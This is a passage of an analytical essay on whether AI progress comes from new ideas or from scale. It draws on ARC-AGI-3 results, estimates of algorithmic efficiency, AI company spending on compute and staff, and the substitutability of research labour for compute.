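The setup here is the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it grew long. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

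Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further without changing any network. Their harness has a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With two Claude models, it scored about 99 percent on the public games. That score is slightly inflated, because the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. Even so, much of what had looked like an inability to learn came from the software around the model.

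Better software doesn't explain all the progress. In the standard setup, the score of OpenAI's leading model rose from 7.8 percent in July to 62.7 percent in September with a new model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra inventing a compact notation for the state of each game and for its own plans. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Outsiders can't tell how much of the new model's gain came from scale and how much from new ideas, because OpenAI hasn't explained how it built the model.

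The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said both before and after Astra's result that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and he may be right. But in March ARC Prize had written that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach, and by September a machine was adapting to its games more efficiently than most people. Innovation requires much more than winning a game, but a machine had achieved the part that ARC Prize could measure within six months.

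### Counting the missing insights

If transformative AI needs new discoveries, one could try to forecast it by counting them. The Median Group, a small research organisation, built an insight-based timeline model on this idea. The model starts from a dated list of past insights that the group judged important for AI, and it assumes that new ones will keep arriving at a roughly steady rate. To get a timeline, a forecaster then needs only the number of insights still to come.

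That number is the trouble. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the list has 80 insights from the past 80 years, or one a year. Nobody has seen a finished list, so the total has to be a guess. A common way to express this kind of ignorance is a Pareto distribution, which says that the chance of needing more than n insights in total is

P(total > n) = (80/n)^α, for n above 80

where a larger α means more confidence that the end is near. With α = 1, there is an even chance that the total is above 160, so the median forecast is 80 more years. With α = 2 the median total falls to 113, and the forecast to 33 years. The historical record is the same in both cases. All that changed is a number that the record can't settle.

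The list also depends on how finely the forecaster counts insights. Reasoning before answering could count as one insight, or chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its steps) could count separately from the reinforcement learning that later made it work so well. Counting more finely does no harm if the forecaster treats past and future alike, because the rate and the number remaining rise together. But people know the past in much more detail than the future. "Continual learning" looks like one missing insight today, but a historian might eventually record it as four. Someone who names five missing abilities and divides by one insight a year will predict five years, but counting the future as finely as the past, at four insights per ability, would give twenty.

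It is also doubtful that insights arrive at a steady rate, because the number of researchers has changed enormously over those decades and AI systems may now find some of the missing ideas themselves. Some of those ideas may prove unnecessary, as when saved notes partly replace continual learning. Counting insights is useful mainly for making people state how many discoveries they expect, but it can't show whether they are right.

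### Missing ingredients have turned up before

Defenders of scaling can point to a series of failed objections, such as Marcus's 2022 suggestion that deep learning might be nearing diminishing returns. Anyone who now claims that scaling lacks something essential should therefore expect some skepticism.

The ARC record shows, though, that scale was only part of the reason such objections failed. It took reasoning, rather than bigger pre-trained models, to solve the 2019 puzzles. Critics who said the field needed something new were right, but many were wrong about how long it would take. Large computers may have helped it come so quickly, because they let researchers try an idea and exploit it within months. Sutskever plays this down, noting that AlexNet needed two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people were convinced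 by the Transformer only as it kept working at larger and larger scales, so a laboratory with 50 ideas and few chips might not recognise the good one.

Unsolved research problems make it hard to predict a date, because researchers can be a month or thirty years from the answer and their daily work may look much the same. As Sutskever pointed out, the ease with which people learn shows that a solution exists, but this doesn't mean that anyone is close to finding it. Past problems that were solved quickly are weak evidence that the next one will be, because easier problems tend to be solved first and the remaining ones may be harder.

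Sutskever's position is also hard to refute with test scores, since he expects them to keep rising. A better test would be to put a model in an unfamiliar workplace, with no practice environment built for the job, and see whether it improved over several months as a new employee would. If a much larger model trained by today's methods could do that, Sutskever would be wrong about the hundredfold increase. If models kept winning at games and contests but still couldn't learn a job this way, his claim about "something important" would be more plausible.

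## How much of past progress came from ideas, and how much from scale?

AI has progressed since 2012 through both more compute and better ways of using it. Estimating how much each contributed would show how much the field has depended on discoveries so far, which is at least some guide to how much it will depend on them later.

Economists have an old method for this sort of problem, called growth accounting. When a country's output grows faster than its workforce and machinery can explain, they attribute the rest to better technology. AI researchers do much the same. A scaling law tells them how much a model should have improved from extra training compute alone, and they count any further improvement as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues write the simplest version as

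C = A × T

where C is ability on a suitable scale, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers estimate C and T, then divide to get A. Suppose a new model uses 4.5 times as much compute as last year's, and is as good as last year's methods would have made it with 13.5 times as much. Efficiency has then tripled, because 13.5 / 4.5 = 3.

So A is whatever the compute figures don't explain. Calling all of it "ideas" is generous, because it includes cleaner text, more practice on the tests and any errors in the compute estimates as well as new network designs.

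### Three times a year, or ten?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the earlier standard estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They changed the formula so that each adjustable value in a model and each word of its training text could count for more every year, and estimated the yearly increase. They found that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which is close to a threefold gain each year.

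Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started instead from the task lengths that METR measures, known as time horizons. They took two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the methods stay the same while the compute varies. This gave them s, the percentage by which 1 percent more compute lengthens the horizon. Then, with all growth rates in logarithms,

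growth in A = (growth in time horizon / s) − growth in T

The estimate was a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 37. It includes some of the gains from training after the text-prediction stage, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, but it depends on only two families of models.

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 estimate, has since raised his own. In February 2026 he guessed a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026). Some of the support comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The yearly savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, and they called the method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after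 xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be an implausible gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times a year.

Fitting a formula to many models avoids such absurdities, but the estimates can still be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A company with excellent methods might build a leading model from a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival uses far more and does no better. Someone comparing the two would underestimate how much extra data helps, and so credit too much of the improvement over the years to better methods. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the comparison would credit too little to methods.

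In a rough check, Whitfill compared the exponent for data in the Chinchilla formula from controlled experiments, about 0.37, with the one from the 2024 fit, about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the fit overstates the logarithm of the yearly growth factor about ninefold, and growth of three times a year would shrink to 1.13 times. Whitfill warned that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, but Ho accepted that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

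Ho still thinks a gain of several-fold a year is likely, partly because different methods support that estimate. In a fairly direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad exam-style test, with the same training compute. Ho calculates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year from this.

### Splitting the credit

Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. At 4.5 times, with efficiency tripling, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. The two factors multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

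ideas' share = ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5) = 1.10 / 2.60 = 42 percent

The same sum for the other estimates gives very different splits:

| Efficiency growth per year | Source | Ideas' share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's 2026 range | 32% |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 42% |
| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues | 45% |
| 10 times | Ho's 2026 best guess | 60% |
| 50 times | High end of Ho's 2026 range | 72% |

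People can cite the second row to argue that progress comes mostly from scale, or the fourth to argue that it comes mostly from ideas, without misreading the evidence.

The larger numbers are hard to believe if A measures new algorithms. Ho compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the newer methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks aren't very different in design. The 2024 estimate raises a similar doubt because, compounded over about nine years, it implies a 22,000-fold saving, and Ho and colleagues noted that they had never directly observed one that large.

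### A few ideas that gained from scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments to find the missing gains. They first ran ablations, changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring how much compute the model then needed to reach the same error. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network during training) and the way the network represents word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

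Improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their individual gains suggests that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language models commonly used before the Transformer, but it was actually 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, but could still explain a gain of only about 76 times at small scale, not 22,000.

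They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. Above the error that no model can remove, the LSTM's error fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) and the Transformer's to C^(−0.093), where C is now training compute. The difference between those exponents looks small, but its effect accumulates. If the two networks have the same error,

a × C_old^(−0.067) = b × C_new^(−0.093)

where a and b are constants. Solving for the LSTM's compute, C_old, shows that it grows as C_new^1.39. The saving, C_old / C_new, therefore grows as C_new^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. An older-style Transformer, without most of the refinements made since 2017, had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. Those refinements helped by roughly the same factor at every scale.

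The other improvement that depended on scale was Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. The old balance wasted little compute in small runs but more in larger ones.

Projected to the compute of 2023, the gains since 2012 break down like this:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 times |
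| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total, and the first two rows together account for 88 percent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 case-by-case analysis of selected algorithms, also concluded that the most important advances tended to depend on compute.

The total of 3,360 is shaky. The experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and Ho called it heroic to extrapolate from runs that small across about five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which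 may exaggerate the difference between them. But the same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation, so their importance is better established than the total.

A steady rise in measured efficiency can therefore come from training larger models, without a steady supply of new ideas. Suppose developers add mixture of experts, worth a factor of about two, to their Transformers and then do nothing except train larger ones. Their efficiency would double once and then stay flat when measured against an ordinary Transformer, but it would rise about 63 percent every year when measured against an LSTM, even though they had no new ideas after the first year.

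### When ideas need compute

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme rule to show how much this matters:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, ability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. Better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Compare it with the standard rule:

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Ability if C = A × T | Ability if C = min(A, T) × T |
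|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the second rule, algorithms that are ten times better do not raise ability if compute stays at 10. Ten times the compute raises ability tenfold with the old algorithms and a hundredfold with the better ones, so most of the hundredfold gain requires both better algorithms and more compute.

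AI's history resembles a move from the first row to the last, since algorithms and compute improved together. Both rules give the same rise for that move, from 100 to 10,000, and growth accounting attributes half of that rise to ideas in each case. The rules give different results only when one input stops growing, which hasn't happened yet.

The strict rule is surely too pessimistic about ideas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have it. With compute fixed, they might have looked for other methods, as some university laboratories do. There is some evidence for this, since people who set out to improve small training runs have evidently found many ways to do so. The training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute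 to better algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed and now modest level of ability, considerably more than one would expect from the ablations.

### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic" is the wrong word for progress that comes mostly from data. By his account, Llama 2 and the much stronger Qwen3 have nearly identical designs and training setups. But Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the abilities that developers test. Millidge attributes Qwen3's advantage mostly to this difference in training data.

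He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed a test: train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran essentially this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations, a tiny amount by current standards. On fairly easy benchmarks, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

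Those factors overlap too. Multiplied, they would give 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They also doubt that data matters this much more than recipes in large models. Junk data does more harm in a small network because it has little capacity, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier dataset. Many recipe improvements also exist to stop large runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

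If Millidge is even partly right, much of the progress the accounts credit to ideas was closer to engineering. Companies can budget for specialists to write and check examples, and they can test a new text filter by training a model on the text it keeps. But most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same scrape of the web, and companies can't keep finding better subsets of the same text indefinitely.

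Some of the progress credited to better data also comes from compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. The gain appears to be more than thirtyfold only because the figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

### What the ideas cost to find

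Even when an improvement plainly came from an idea, developing it took compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used around 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight older chips.

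A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so the developers already knew the results would be identical. Testing them could still require many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across machines, used negligible total computation but hundreds of times as much hardware capacity as the Transformer paper.

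Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute grew faster, so a typical published idea has needed a shrinking fraction of the compute in a leading company's largest training run. This seems to help researchers who have ideas but limited compute.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported for ideas that worked, though. The total leaves out failed attempts, most of the later tests at large scale and everything the leading companies keep secret, and these omissions could be very large. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The reverse problem, in which a good idea looks bad at small scale, may be worse. An LSTM can be more efficient than a Transformer in a small enough run, which supports Patel's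 point that a laboratory with few chips might not recognise a good idea.

### From past growth to today's bottleneck

Growth accounting credits progress to the inputs that grew, which may not be the ones in short supply now. The laboratory described earlier had forty promising ideas and only enough chips to test five. If it buys many more chips and its models improve, an accountant will correctly report that compute produced nearly all of the gain. But by then it may have tested all forty ideas, and the next million dollars may do more good if spent on researchers. Compute accounts for a large share of past progress partly because companies were able to buy more of it.

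The split also leaves out the experimental compute needed to develop the better methods counted in A. The 45 percent share for ideas in the table above comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who assume in their forecasts that experimental compute is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress. On that assumption, all progress, including the 45 percent, traces back to compute, and halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable, and how far extra researchers could make up for missing chips is a separate question.

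The accounts are weakest for the most recent years. Companies have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, and the most detailed experiments leave out reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though the models cost more to use. In February 2026 Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. If so, the balance between ideas and scale may already have shifted from the one in the long-run figures.

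Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the questions people ultimately care about, such as how far algorithms could improve with total compute held constant, from narrower ones that researchers can readily study. The historical record mostly helps answer the narrower ones. It gives good reason to expect measured efficiency gains to slow if training compute stops growing, at least until researchers turn to methods that suit a fixed compute budget. It is much less useful for predicting when another idea as valuable as the Transformer will arrive, because one such idea in eleven years is not enough to estimate a rate.

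## What are AI companies short of?

Growth accounting mostly shows what companies managed to buy in the past. Their current budgets are a better guide to what they need now, because a company that could progress faster by moving money from staff to chips would presumably do so.

Suppose a laboratory spends $80 million a year on compute and $20 million on staff, and has already shifted money between the two until the last dollar does equal good in either place. One percent more compute costs $800,000, and 1 percent more staff costs $200,000. Since each dollar buys the same amount of progress, the extra compute must add four times as much progress as the extra staff. In general,

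compute's share of spending = pK / (pK + wL) = ε_K / (ε_K + ε_L)

Here K and L are the quantities of compute and labour, and p and w are their prices. ε_K is the elasticity of output with respect to compute, which is the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1 percent. ε_L is the same for labour. If doubling both inputs doubles output, the two elasticities add to one, and compute's share of spending equals its elasticity, which is 0.8 here.

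The result is about percentages, not dollars. An extra dollar helps as much when spent on people as on chips, unless something prevents the company from buying what it wants. If suppliers ration chips, the company spends less on them than it would like, and chips' share of spending understates how much more chips would help. Slow hiring has the same effect on staff's share.

The budget shares also depend on managers' beliefs. If managers overrate scaling, they will buy too many chips, and an economist who studies their budget will conclude that chips are very productive. If a laboratory needs an undiscovered idea, its budget won't show whether it is looking in the right place.

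### Where the money goes

Compute cost more than everything else combined at the three companies in Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The dollar figures that Epoch AI collected give these shares of total expenses:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
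| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings, and Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections late in the year. Serving customers isn't research, so the useful comparison is between the first and third rows. MiniMax spent 3.0 times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent 2.5 times as much. If both companies were spending their money well and could buy what they wanted, 1 percent more compute would have helped them roughly 2.5 to 3 times as much as 1 percent more staff. The true ratio is probably higher, since the staff figures include some people who worked in sales or administration.

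Anthropic's 2026 prospectus gives firmer numbers for a much larger company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026) puts staff costs at $4.8 billion for the first nine months, including $1.7 billion in the third quarter. Staff therefore cost about $3.1 billion in the first half. Compute and infrastructure cost nearly three times as much, although that figure includes compute for customers.

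Compute is also growing faster than staff. Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, or about 2.5 times a year, while Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows four times a year. Some of that difference would arise even if chips had become no more useful relative to people, because each dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power every year and researchers haven't been getting cheaper.

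### What research compute is for

Only a small share of research compute goes into the training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models cost about a tenth of that. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for three to five and a half months, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The $5 billion figure is uncertain because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year had ended.

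Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether other companies had a similar pattern. For each released model, they converted the training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. Final runs came to 12.3 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

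These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people fix failed jobs or wait for results. The remaining 80 to 90 percent of spending paid for experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the companies never released.

Even so, much of the demand for chips comes from people trying to find out what works. Whether people call the bottleneck compute or research, they may be thinking of the same untested ideas. Much of the testing is routine tuning, so the spending isn't evidence that the field needs a great discovery. But if companies already knew how to build their next model, they could skip most of these experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked. MiniMax's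 higher share for final runs fits that idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

### Asking the researchers

Budgets reflect managers' views, but AI Impacts has also surveyed AI researchers, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. It asked them to estimate how much less progress there would have been if the past decade had brought only half as much of some input. The inputs were researcher effort, work on training datasets, funding, progress in algorithms and the fall in the cost of hardware.

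The question comes close to asking for an elasticity, but the answers are a poor way to rank bottlenecks, partly because "half" meant a different reduction for different inputs. For researchers, the 2016 question gave the example of 500 people instead of 1,000. If the elasticity is 0.5, that cuts output by 29 percent, because 0.5^0.5 = 0.71. For hardware, the question supposed that costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which would leave chips four times as expensive at the end of the decade. A fixed budget would then buy a quarter as many chips, which would cut output by 50 percent at the same elasticity. So respondents could report a much bigger loss for hardware while believing that both inputs mattered equally. Funding also overlaps with the other inputs, since less money would have meant fewer people and fewer chips.

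### Chips and power

Prices are the best evidence that chips were scarce in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, although newer chips normally make computing cheaper. Anthropic had agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for an entire data centre and part of another, which was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025.

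Even when chips are expensive, a company's budget shows roughly what they are worth to it, as long as it can buy as many as it wants at that price. Anthropic buys most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Its prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If they do ration chips, extra compute is worth more to Anthropic than its spending suggests.

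So far the leading companies have been able to outbid other users for compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI calculated that if two companies with a combined 20 percent quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips.

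AI chip production is limited partly by factors other than the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists advanced packaging, which assembles the processor and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in 2025. Memory rose from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

An input can limit AI companies even when it makes up a small share of their spending, as electricity does. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner spreads the initial cost over five years, running costs, including electricity, are only about 11 percent of the total, so a company could pay twice as much for power without much trouble. But the data centre can't operate without a power connection, and a company can't always get one by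 next year, even if it's willing to pay more.

OpenAI has coped so far. Its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack arranged five sites totalling 1.43 gigawatts, working with developers who already controlled land, permits and power connections. Building at several sites at once saves time, but only while developers still have such sites to offer.

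### Finance

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used the same expansion to test whether companies could raise enough money. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders still supplied or committed $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and about $15.2 billion for the five data centres, nearly $50 billion in total.

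A separate company borrows the money for the chips, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. The difference is modest for a young company, and part of it exists because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

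Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic's bank balance supports this. Mowshowitz noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, enough to pay for almost six years of compute at its spending rate in the second quarter of 2026. But its commitments for later years are several times larger than that, so it depends on revenue continuing to grow and on lenders staying confident. Confidence can change quickly. EconoTimes reported that shares in three companies that rent out AI computing had fallen more than 30 percent in October.

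The longer-run problem is how much money is needed. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading companies have taken over most of the existing compute, fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

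### Data

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. They spend tens of billions on compute, but some guesses suggest they use around 20 percent of that compute to produce data themselves, so a data shortage can look like a chip shortage in their accounts.

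AI companies can also appear to be short of people. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist instructions that attackers hide in web pages or documents. Designing good tasks requires people skilled at such attacks, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warned that working too fast produces "slop".

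Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects money to overcome the shortage. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, is more doubtful, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks the recording would take months and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. Davidson's argument is stronger where a computer can check artificial examples. Reed's is stronger for skills that people learn over years and rarely write down, because a bigger budget would pay for more cameras but wouldn't shorten the months of recording.

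### Experienced researchers

Companies compete hardest for a small number of people. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered top AI researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the average Anthropic employee cost $107,000 a month in the third quarter of 2026, nearly two-thirds of it in equity.

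The fortunes people have made from AI shares are weaker evidence of scarcity. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the expected average worth of Anthropic's employees at over $40 million, with at least 400 early employees worth $100 million or more. Those sums largely reflect how much the shares rose after employees received them, not what the company was willing to pay to hire them.

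A very large offer to a new recruit is more informative. For $50 million a year, Anthropic could employ about 39 people at its average cost per employee. A company that pays one person that much presumably doesn't think 39 ordinary employees could do the same work. This supports Tadepalli's objection to measuring research by headcount. Anthropic's prospectus also says the density of talent matters more than the amount.

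But high pay doesn't show that someone has rare ideas. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. At a laboratory with that annual budget, a person whose judgement about which experiments to run makes the compute 1 percent more productive is worth $50 million a year, even if they never propose a new method. If the compute budget doubles, so does the value of the same judgement. So pay can rise sharply because companies have bought more chips, even if good ideas are no scarcer than before.

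An employer may also be paying for knowledge of how a rival trains its models, or to stop a rival from hiring the same person. Either can be worth a lot to the company but add very little to the field. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, the total number of researchers stays the same. Higher chip prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but higher salaries are slow to produce new researchers, who need years of experience, some of it with large clusters that few organisations own.

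Large payments for untested ideas would be stronger evidence that investors think a discovery is missing. The investment in Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is the closest example, though its investors may have been paying for his record as much as for his ideas.

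## Can more research labour make up for a shortage of computing power?

A company that can't get enough chips might hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, to try to learn more from the chips it has. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute.

Suppose a laboratory loses nine tenths of its research compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), the guess is that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at a leading company. With those weights, the earlier formula for output becomes

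output = (⅔ K^r + ⅓ L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is compute, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. Both inputs start at 1. If K falls to 0.1, labour would have to grow this much to restore output:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 100 times |
| 0.9 | About 2,600 times |
| 0.7 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | No amount is enough |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1, output is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is compute and L is labour. Cutting compute to a tenth reduces the first factor to 0.215 of its original value, and offsetting that takes a hundredfold increase in labour. If the elasticity is below about 0.85, the laboratory can't restore its original output however many researchers it adds. The answer is therefore very sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

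### Two estimates from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the main attempt in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their model, a company's algorithms improve at the rate

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and F combines compute and labour as in the formula above. θ is a constant for overall productivity, φ reflects whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way.

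Nobody can observe F directly, so they inferred its elasticity from what companies bought. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its mix so that

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to staff, compute per employee rises by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu put together 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and allowed for lasting differences between the companies. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that's right, labour replaces compute readily.

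They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. The number of such experiments is

E = x × K/T

where T is training compute and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. Using E instead of K in the model adds one variable, training compute, to the regression. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

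Suppose that over a decade the price of compute relative to wages falls by 90% and the leading training run grows a hundredfold. Over the same period, a laboratory keeps the same number of staff but buys a hundred times as much research compute. An experiment at a fixed fraction of the leading run's size now needs a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages.

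| What the laboratory buys | Price relative to wages | Amount per researcher | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
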